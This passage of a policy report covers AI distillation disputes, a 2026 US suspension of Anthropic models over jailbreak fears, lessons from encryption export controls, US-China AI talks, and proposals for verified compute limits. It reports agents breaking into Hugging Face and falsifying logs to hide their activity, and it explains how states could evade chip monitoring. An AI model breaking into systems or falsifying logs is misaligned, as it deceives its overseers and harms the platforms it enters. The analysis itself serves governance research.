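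### The distillation dispute

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, requires no break-in. Developers routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. American companies object when competitors distill their models, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use generally forbid it. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models in a memo to a US House committee, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* (2026). Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000.

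Anthropic based its accusations on network addresses, shared payment methods, account data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and reports from other companies. It also said that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. This evidence is fairly specific, but Anthropic did not release the underlying records. Anthropic also competes with the accused firms and supports chip controls, and it argued that distillation strengthened the case for those controls.

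The US government extended the accusations to Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI on 8 September, in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The three agencies said distillation was the "critical core" of the companies' development work, and that the Chinese government probably knew about it.

The dates in the advisory cannot be right. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after V3 and R1. The agencies may have combined several campaigns, since DeepSeek updated its models later.

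China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the accusations had no factual or legal basis. It called distillation a neutral technique, said that American developers had disclosed using it on Chinese models, and accused Washington of a double standard, according to The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry also threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, as Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation.

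Chinese developers almost certainly use American models this way to some extent. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one of the papers, from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and turned them into 10,750 examples for training an Alibaba model. They published this openly and warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work.

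It is harder to tell how much of Chinese developers' progress comes from distillation. An American official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the developers called it one factor among several. If each exchange that Anthropic counted averaged 2,000 tokens (fragments of words), the 16 million exchanges came to about 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion, more than 460 times as many. That many exchanges could not replace general training, but they could matter a great deal later, when a developer teaches a trained model particular skills. DeepSeek used only about 800,000 examples to pass much of R1's reasoning ability to smaller models. Distillation therefore probably explains more of the progress in skills such as coding than of the improvement in the underlying models.

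Developers can close suspicious accounts, hide a model's reasoning and share warnings with each other. Anthropic said early evidence showed its newer safeguards cutting the data distillers collected by 90% to 99%. But IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) relays unverified, anonymous claims that the Chinese developers then turned to OpenAI, whose defences were looser. If the claims are right, the American companies have the same problem CoCom's members had, because the least careful supplier sets the level of protection.

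### The June 2026 suspension

The US government briefly tried to keep foreigners from using two AI models. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The two had the same underlying capabilities, but Fable had more safeguards and was for general use. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic could not immediately separate foreign users from the rest, so it shut both models down for all customers, as its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains.

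Officials feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, or bypass their safeguards. Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said that other public models could do the same, and that applying this standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

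In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, and on 30 June Anthropic announced that the controls had been relaxed. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the company promised to give federal officials early access to future models for testing. Anthropic also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how severe jailbreaks are.

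While the order lasted, it kept Americans as well as foreigners from using the models. A narrower version would require developers to know every user's nationality, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to consider whether they need to check it. Nationality checks might not stop distillers, who already use false accounts and resellers. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI alleged that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

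### Models that anyone can download

A developer that releases a model's weights cannot take them back, and users can remove the safeguards. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models, but it exempted published weights.

Open-weight models limit what secrecy can achieve. If they are six months behind the best closed models, a thief who steals a closed model's weights gains about six months, because after that anyone can download a model as good. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. Its estimate for Chinese models, which now include many of the strongest open-weight models, was seven months. A reasonable range is therefore three to seven months, though the lag varies widely between tasks.

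If open-weight developers rely on distilling the leading companies' answers and borrowing their methods, better secrecy at those companies would slow these developers too, and so gain more time. But no American security measure can stop a Chinese company from publishing a model it trained independently.

### What happened with encryption

The United States spent most of the 1990s trying to keep strong encryption software from foreigners so that its intelligence agencies could keep reading their messages. Until 1996 it treated most such software as a munition. From 1992 officials readily approved exports of some products with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values, few enough for a group of computers to try them all. Netscape therefore offered a web browser with 128-bit keys in the United States and a weaker version abroad.

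As computers got faster, the keys allowed under the limit soon became practical to break. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a 40-bit key in eight days, using idle computers. At the end of 1996 the government began allowing 56-bit keys under certain conditions, which took 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as much work to break as 40-bit keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

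Strong encryption was already available abroad. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote a free program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in 1991, and it quickly spread overseas on the internet. Federal investigators investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charges. The rules did not cover printed books, so MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, and volunteers in Europe later rebuilt a version of PGP from printed pages. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

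In 1995 the controls also faced a court challenge from Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program he had written as a student. A federal judge ruled that source code was speech under the First Amendment, and in 1999 two of three appeal judges agreed that the licensing system was unconstitutional. The appeal court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing, so the case never produced a binding precedent. From January 2000, companies could export encryption of any strength to most non-government buyers after a technical review, and publishing source code required little more than a notice.

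The controls probably delayed strong encryption in ordinary products for several years, though anyone determined to have it could get PGP. In 2015, researchers found that the controls had also left a vulnerability, because many websites still accepted the weak export keys of the 1990s and attackers could trick modern browsers into using them.

AI differs from encryption in ways that favour control. PGP ran on a home computer, whereas a model with a trillion one-byte weights needs at least 13 H100s, each with 80 gigabytes of memory, just to hold the weights. Serving millions of users takes far more. Competent programmers could also write encryption software from published mathematics, but training a frontier model is hugely expensive. The legal argument against control may be weaker too, because the judges in Bernstein's case stressed that programmers read source code to exchange ideas, and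 nobody can read a trillion numbers that way. Small models are much more like PGP, since they run on a laptop and spread as easily.

A later attempt to control software ran into a different problem, which was that it could also restrict defensive work. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's successor, added tools for creating and operating "intrusion software" to its control list, to keep spyware from repressive governments. When the US government proposed a rule to implement the controls in 2015, security researchers objected that they would need licences to report a flaw to a foreign company or discuss one with a foreign colleague. The government withdrew the proposal and went back to Wassenaar to seek changes. In 2017 Wassenaar's members exempted disclosing flaws and responding to attacks, but the American rule took effect only in 2022. The suspension of Fable 5 raised the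 same difficulty, because officials were worried about its skill at finding flaws in code, which defenders use every day.

### The cost to safety research and to trust

Researchers outside the laboratories need a model's weights to study how it works internally. They can usually only send prompts to a closed model, so they do much of their detailed work on open-weight models that trail the frontier. Defences against distillation can make prompting less useful too. Safety testers often send a model thousands of similar prompts, which Anthropic lists as a sign of distillation. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to subtly alter a model's answers when they suspect distillation, so a researcher wrongly suspected of it could unknowingly publish false results. Hiding a model's reasoning also prevents outsiders from checking it for signs of deception.

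Compartmentalizing information within a laboratory may keep safety staff from seeing enough of a system to judge its risks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' level 4 also includes reviews of what employees publish. Their level 2 includes protection for whistleblowers, which would matter more as the other restrictions tightened.

Secrecy can also lead states to misjudge each other. If American and Chinese laboratories worked in sealed sites with cleared staff, neither government could easily tell whether the other was racing ahead, holding back or building a weapon. Scher considers resident auditors and interviews with researchers as ways to check limits on AI research, but both would require a laboratory to let outsiders near the people and documents that level 5 is meant to isolate. Without such access, each side has to guess and may guess wrongly, as Ken Alibek did about American biological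 weapons.

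## US-China talks on AI, 2023 to 2026

The American and Chinese governments have tried talking about AI to reduce the guesswork that secrecy causes. Their leaders have discussed it at five summits since November 2023.

| Meeting | Result | Who confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | Plan for officials to discuss AI risks | Both governments |
| Geneva, May 2024 | One round of talks, no agreement | Both governments |
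| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Plan for a new government dialogue | China's foreign ministry, and American press reports |
| Washington, September 2026 | The dialogue, and a channel for AI incidents | Both governments, in separate texts |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in major military decisions, and "joint guardrails" | American officials, with a more general statement from China |

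The dialogue and the incident channel are confidence-building measures, which lower the risk of misunderstanding without limiting capabilities. The statements about human control are declarations about how the two countries will use AI. Neither country has accepted a cap on its chips, training runs or the models it may build, or agreed to any verification by the other.

### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

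Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. Both governments announced afterwards that their officials would hold talks on AI. Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about setting up an emergency channel, according to the Los Angeles Times.

US and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Four attendees told a newspaper that the Americans arrived with high hopes but soon lost them. The Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. The talks produced no agreement, and there was no second round while Biden was president.

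Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, says Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Their suspicion is understandable, because the United States was ahead and already withholding chips, and a limit that applies equally to both countries can still keep the weaker one behind. The Soviet Union had the same problem with the American freeze proposal of 1964.

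Sullivan also thinks that Chinese officials were less interested in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, so warnings about losing control of it sounded abstract to them. Scott Kennedy, who studies the Chinese economy at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says China sees several races instead of one and cares more about spreading AI through manufacturing and the rest of its economy. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that China chose this path. He points out that the heads of leading Chinese laboratories complain about a shortage of computing power, and that some have said they may never catch up.

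Whether China is trying to build AGI affects what the two countries could bargain over. If it isn't, it gives up nothing by agreeing to limits on AGI, and it can say that the Americans are responsible for stopping the danger. If Remler is right, China would be giving up something it wants and would expect something in return.

Biden and Xi met again in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the statement. It covers only the decision to use the weapons, so software could still detect an attack, recommend targets and prepare orders, as long as a person made the final decision, perhaps with only a few minutes to do it. The Los Angeles Times describes the statement more broadly, as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control.

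The Lima statement required little of either country. The United States had already made the same commitment on its own in 2022, and one of its officials had publicly urged China and Russia to match it. Checking compliance would require each country to show a rival how it launches its nuclear weapons, which no nuclear power is likely to allow. But China had now put its name to a commitment about AI, which Sullivan called "a breaking of the seal".

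### The revival after Mythos

Sullivan advised the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue, but he says it didn't seem particularly interested. The administration changed its mind in spring 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company kept it from general release. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the model had alarmed both governments. The two governments quietly discussed reviving the idea of an emergency channel before Trump's state visit to Beijing in May.

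Aalok Mehta, a colleague of Kennedy's, said that almost no American policymakers favoured formal talks with China on governing AI, because they believed the winner of the race would take everything. In April a White House office had accused Chinese actors of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

On 19 May China's foreign ministry confirmed that Trump and Xi had agreed on a government dialogue about AI, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the two sides planned to hold the first such talks under Trump before Xi's visit to Washington on 24 September.

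Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators attributed the American interest to fear that China was gaining the upper hand, particularly after it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai in July. That explanation is hard to reconcile with what Remler heard from Chinese technologists, many of whom were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair".

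The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, met in New York on 20 September to negotiate on trade. The official Chinese report, carried in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), mentions in a single sentence that they also discussed AI.

### The Washington agreement

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own list of results. According to the White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and agreed to set up a communication channel for SI incidents. The Chinese text, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), contains the same two commitments but calls the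 talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese text puts it in November.

Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence". Researchers usually use "superintelligence" only for a system far more capable than any human, so an American statement about "SI incidents" can appear to cover only future systems when it also covers existing ones. The White House said Xi had agreed to the new term. China's foreign ministry said only that it attached importance to the American position and respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

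Both governments confirm the dialogue and the channel, but neither text defines an incident. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that it was unclear how serious an event would have to be to count as one, or what each side would tell the other. The Chinese text also reports that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, but does not mention AI in that connection.

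Trump showed little interest in going further. He said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

### Shenzhen and after

Bessent described more ambitious plans on 10 November. The Straits Times reported that he expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before their release and how to keep human judgement in command. Sharing test methods would help both countries spot dangerous abilities, but a developer can also use a good test of hacking skill to learn what to improve.

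Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He also described the agreement more narrowly in the same interview, saying that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. The Straits Times reported the interview in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

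The broad version could rule out a drone that picks its own target, while the narrow version would allow such a drone once a commander had started the operation. Neither Bessent nor anyone else has defined "major". "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word used in the Lima statement, because an officer who approves whatever the software recommends is still involved.

China has not described the understanding in these terms. In Xinhua's account of the meeting, carried in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination against the safety risks of AI and said AI should always remain under human control, but the account does not mention military decisions. More than a week after the summit, neither government had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge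 of military AI*, 2026). The understanding would also be hard to verify, because a missile looks the same from outside whether a person or a program ordered the launch.

Trump made a further promise on 20 November, telling reporters that "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He did not say what they would cover or when the two governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The day before, he had told the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, as Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports. The two statements are compatible if he objects to rules made by international bodies but not to a bargain between two leaders.

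It is not clear whether the dialogue held its November session. The Korea Times had taken "the next exchange" to mean the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen, which did take place. But Reuters, Xinhua and NPR, in their reports on the summit, did not describe a separate session where officials compared test methods or settled how the incident channel would work. Veja reported on 19 November that the two sides still had to agree on the channel's details.

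Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in December. They could use the meeting to specify the guardrails and put the incident channel into operation, though neither has promised to. They will also have to deal with trade, since they extended their truce by only two months beyond 10 November.

### What earlier hotlines can teach

Some commentators have likened the incident channel to the Cold War hotline, which is remembered as the "red telephone" but was a pair of teleprinters. During the Cuban missile crisis, one of Khrushchev's letters took about 12 hours to reach Kennedy, and in June 1963 the two governments agreed to connect their capitals directly. They chose text so that leaders would have time to think and translators would make fewer mistakes.

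The 1963 agreement reserved the hotline for emergencies but did not define the term, so the leaders decided for themselves when to send a message. A military team with Russian translators staffed the American end at the Pentagon day and night and tested the line every hour.

The hotline was useful in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when the two leaders exchanged about 20 messages. After Israeli forces attacked an American spy ship, the USS *Liberty*, President Johnson used the line to explain that American aircraft were flying to the ship's aid and were not joining the war. But the hotline could not ensure that leaders were honest. When President Carter protested about the invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the Soviet troops, which Carter publicly said was untrue.

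The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 dealt with more routine dangers. American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other for years, and in 1967 an American destroyer collided with two Soviet ships in two days. The agreement barred captains from simulating attacks on the other side's ships and required them to signal their manoeuvres when close by. Each side also had to warn of exercises that might endanger shipping. Naval attachés passed on complaints, and officers from both navies met every year to review the incidents.

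Soviet negotiators wanted a fixed minimum distance between ships, but the Americans refused. The agreement worked reasonably well without one, probably because the navies could argue at their annual meetings about how close was too close. Dangerous incidents became less common, and the meetings continued through the tense early 1980s. The agreement could not stop deliberate collisions. In 1988, two Soviet ships bumped two American ones in the Black Sea in a dispute over territorial waters.

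Most of the incidents the AI channel would handle are closer to incidents at sea, although the channel has been described as a hotline. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that a likely trigger for using it would be an AI agent accessing websites or other online systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, expects it to be used only for serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

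A low threshold for using the line would produce more messages, but it would also give the staff practice before a crisis. If the governments used the line only for disasters, they might first use it when each already suspected the other of an attack. They could send ordinary incidents to technical staff and the most serious ones to the leaders. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

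Triolo thinks technical staff could work from existing AI safety institutions or new regulators. So far, Bessent and He Lifeng, who also lead the trade negotiations, have handled much of the diplomacy. In contrast, the Incidents at Sea meetings brought together naval officers who knew how ships behave and did not also have to negotiate tariffs.

AI incidents are also harder to interpret than a near miss between ships. A captain could see the other vessel, but a government whose power company has been hacked may not know whether an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory or was sent by an American intelligence agency. The laboratory may also be slow to find out. When nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, they tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Triolo says that before the two governments could warn each other, both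 would need laws or rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments.

Even an honest warning carries some risk for the sender, because if the United States tells China that an agent has got into a particular network, it also reveals that the network has a weakness. Triolo therefore expects the channel's durability to depend on how it protects sensitive information. This is a smaller version of the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control.

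The record of other US-China channels gives further reason for caution, since a crisis channel is of limited use if one side answers only when relations are good. China suspended several military talks in August 2022, after the speaker of the House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and restored them only at Woodside. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the American defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China declined the call and said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere.

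### Why the results have been modest

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said after the Washington summit that its limited results might be close to the most the two countries could achieve. The United States leads in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. On that view, neither has much reason to accept real limits, because the United States would be giving up its advantage and China would be accepting second place. McGuire still thinks talks could help both governments understand the risks. The promises made in Shenzhen go further than the September texts, but they have not been written down, so they are only weak evidence that the two countries can achieve more than he suggested.

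Each side also suspects the other's motives for talking. Some Americans fear that China will plead weakness to win concessions, as they believe it did when joining the World Trade Organization and when negotiating with the Obama administration on cyber theft. Remler wants the United States to approach the talks with "clear-eyed expectations". Bessent says that the agreement on military AI has nothing to do with the competition, and that American laboratories need to stay ahead to defend against dangerous Chinese models.

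The Chinese government says that every country has an equal right to develop AI and that American controls obstruct it. China set out this position in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, and its foreign and commerce ministries objected to the November 2026 chip rule. Chinese commentators add that more restrictions will only push the country's companies towards self-sufficiency.

Chinese officials have been much vaguer about calls to slow AI development. After the Washington summit, foreign minister Wang Yi said the two leaders had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Neither the Chinese text from Washington nor Xinhua's account of Xi's remarks in Shenzhen mentions slowing AI development. The headline of The Express Tribune's *China says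 dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) suggests Beijing sees the talks as compatible with faster progress. China might welcome a pause that let it catch up, but a pause that preserved the current gap would look much like the trap Sullivan described.

Sam Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks the most realistic aim for now is for the two governments to compare their views of the risks and what each can do at home to reduce them. Neither would have to trust the other's promises, and the comparison might at least show whether Chinese officials still see the dangers they dismissed in Geneva as theoretical.

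## Proposals for verified limits on frontier AI

The US and Chinese governments have so far mostly talked, but researchers outside government have begun drafting the agreements they think will be necessary. One of the most detailed, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley published it in November 2025. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, proposed Plan A, under which the United States and China would instead keep improving AI at a pace they agreed on.

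### The draft agreement

The MIRI researchers believe that building superintelligence with anything like today's methods would probably lead to human extinction, and they argue that even a 10% chance would justify a halt. No country could achieve a halt alone. They estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, it might be a couple of years before somebody else caught up.

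The draft agreement measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that chips perform.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it, and it may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

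DeepSeek trained V3 with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the upper limit would have banned training a model that was already on the market when the researchers wrote the draft. They set the limit low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model. The draft would let people keep using existing models and let officials make exceptions for self-driving cars or medical technology.

Each country would have 120 days to place every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Large data centres could stay where they were and remain privately owned. Governments would update their chip registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory onwards.

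The draft would prohibit research that advances general-purpose AI and research that makes the agreement harder to verify, such as work on spreading a training run across many small sites.

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries that did not join, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group restricts nuclear exports. Members could normally sell chips to each other, so the United States would have to lift most of its current restrictions on chip sales to China. Sales of chip-making machines between members would need the consent of an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The United States could therefore still block sales of ASML's best machines to China. The MIRI researchers wanted this stricter rule in case a country joined, built up a chip industry and then left.

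The researchers acknowledge that neither government is ready to sign this agreement, so they propose building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Chips could also be collected in stages, from sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days and from sites above 10,000 in the next thirty. Inspectors would find this easier to manage, but a government that meant to cheat would have longer to hide its smaller clusters.

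### A ceiling that rises

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out Plan A, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote parts of the scenario, the two governments would take joint control of the chip supply, locate existing chips and move them into data centres that each side's auditors could inspect. AI companies would keep training and selling models below a capability ceiling that both countries would raise together. In the mid-2030s they would pause at models about as able as the most brilliant humans and use them to work out how to make more powerful models safe.

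The two proposals differ over how long an agreement can last. The AI Futures Project expects any deal to break down eventually, as New START did, so it wants to finish the safety work within a decade or two. The MIRI researchers reply, in effect, that nobody can schedule a solution to an unsolved scientific problem. They consider it an irresponsible gamble to plan on having AI do the safety research, because early systems may not be capable or trustworthy enough.

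The two governments would give up less under Plan A, so they and companies should be more willing to accept it. But the plan needs a workable measure of capability. The MIRI draft agreement limits FLOP instead, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Raising Plan A's ceiling also requires repeated agreement between rivals, and *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedures for making such decisions. Under the MIRI draft, by contrast, a Council acts by consensus and either country can veto a change, so a deadlock would normally leave the limits unchanged.

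### Checking compliance

Both proposals depend on much the same sequence of checks.

Governments first declare their chips, listing the type, number, location and connections of each cluster. This requires laws and paperwork but no new technology.

Inspectors then compare the declarations with other evidence. If factory and sales records show that a country received a million chips and its register lists 985,000, it must account for the other 15,000. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to hunting for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and a country that cheats could spread training over many buildings. Power use also helps inspectors detect the largest sites, which are visible to satellites. The records would be weakest for chips that China makes for itself, unless inspectors could enter its factories.

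Next, inspectors visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to show that none leave. Scher and Thiergart say this could begin immediately if governments allowed it. Chips could eventually report their own location by measuring how quickly they exchange signals with servers around the world. But an owner who extracted a chip's secret digital key could fake the reports, so the chips must resist tampering. The MIRI draft relies on an outside estimate that it would take two to five years to develop security good enough to stop a state from cheating covertly.

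The fourth step is confirming what the declared chips are computing, and it is technically the hardest. A chip that is answering customers' questions looks much like one that is training a new model. Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways to tell:

- Security features inside the chips could keep a record of what they run.
- Taps on the cables between chips could copy the traffic, which inspectors would compare with the declared work.
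- Power meters and other sensors could estimate how much computing took place, to check that the declared work accounts for all of it.

In the last two methods, inspectors would rerun some of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a MIRI design that uses network taps and examines randomly selected records on machines with no outside connection. The operator must commit to its records before learning which ones the inspectors will choose.

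These checks would have to detect very small violations. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes roughly 281,000 chip-hours on H100s. A data centre with 100,000 of them has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so a prohibited run of that size would use only about 0.4% of its capacity. Power meters alone could easily miss that, but sampling the data centre's records would work better. If 0.4% of the records were false and rerunning the computation behind a false record always exposed it, about 770 random samples would give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

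Inspectors could also restrict the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest isolating groups of, say, 128 chips so that they can send out text but cannot exchange the much larger amounts of data needed to train across groups. They think this needs only minor changes to existing technology.

Finally, verifiers have to look for undeclared sites. The main methods are whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies, which Baker and colleagues consider the closest to ready. Their effectiveness is uncertain because it depends on how many people know about a secret project and how loyal they are. Scher suggests copying the US program for reporting financial fraud, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Someone in a secret state project might care more about asylum for their family than about money.

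| Step | Usable now | Needs development |
|---|---|---|
| Declare chips | National registers | Little |
| Compare with production and power use | Sales records, satellite images | Access to chip factories |
| Inspect data centres | Visits, cameras | Tamper-resistant chips, two to five years |
| Confirm what chips compute | Switching chips off, possibly limiting connections | Secure monitoring devices, under two years to design and test one version, then fitting them to chips |
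| Find hidden sites | Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | A reliable way to find small clusters |

Scher and Thiergart made the estimate of under two years in November 2024. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still found that on-chip metering, proof of what a training run had done, and checks that protect privacy were not good enough for a treaty. Astral Codex Ten says the monitoring equipment for Plan A would take another one to two years. Both estimates count from the start of a serious effort, which governments have yet to begin on the necessary scale. Until the tools are ready, the draft agreement's crude fallback is to switch off any chips that inspectors can't check.

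Money is less of an obstacle. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, say the initial monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

### How long a hidden cluster would need

Suppose a government hides 1,000 H100s, which would cost about $31 million at the MIRI researchers' prices. Each chip can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, and the researchers assume that training achieves half of that. The cluster then performs

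1,000 × 1,979 × 10¹² × 0.5 ≈ 9.9 × 10¹⁷ operations a second

and it reaches the prohibited threshold in

10²⁴ ÷ (9.9 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 1.01 million seconds, or about 12 days.

An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts. If the rest of the servers, the network and the cooling use as much again, a cluster of 1,000 H100s needs 1.4 megawatts. That is roughly the average consumption of 1,100 American homes, and it could be hidden in an ordinary factory.

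The table repeats the calculation for other sizes. The last column gives the time for 10²⁶ FLOP, the level at which a 2023 order by President Biden required American developers to report their training runs.

| Hidden H100s | Power | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | 2 years | 200 years |
| 100 | 140 kilowatts | 117 days | 32 years |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 12 days | 3.2 years |
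| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 28 hours | 117 days |

The MIRI researchers think intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 chips. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect one with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. A government could therefore break the 10²⁴ limit within weeks at a site that others might never find. A 10²⁶ run at the same site would take years, during which someone might reveal it. Baker and colleagues designed their methods to oversee thousands of chips running for several months, so they do not claim to be able to verify a 12-day run on 1,000 chips.

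Plan A tolerates some hidden chips. Its forecasters estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing ones. If a country had a million H100-equivalents, the missing 1.5% would be 15,000, enough to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in 78 days. The forecasters argue that a secret project of that size would fall steadily behind the monitored ones and need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. This seems sound as long as the monitored projects keep advancing, which they would under Plan A but not under MIRI's halt. The estimate is shaky, though, because the forecasters say in *additional research for plan a* that their team had differing intuitions about covert projects and remains substantially uncertain.

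### Better algorithms and hidden research

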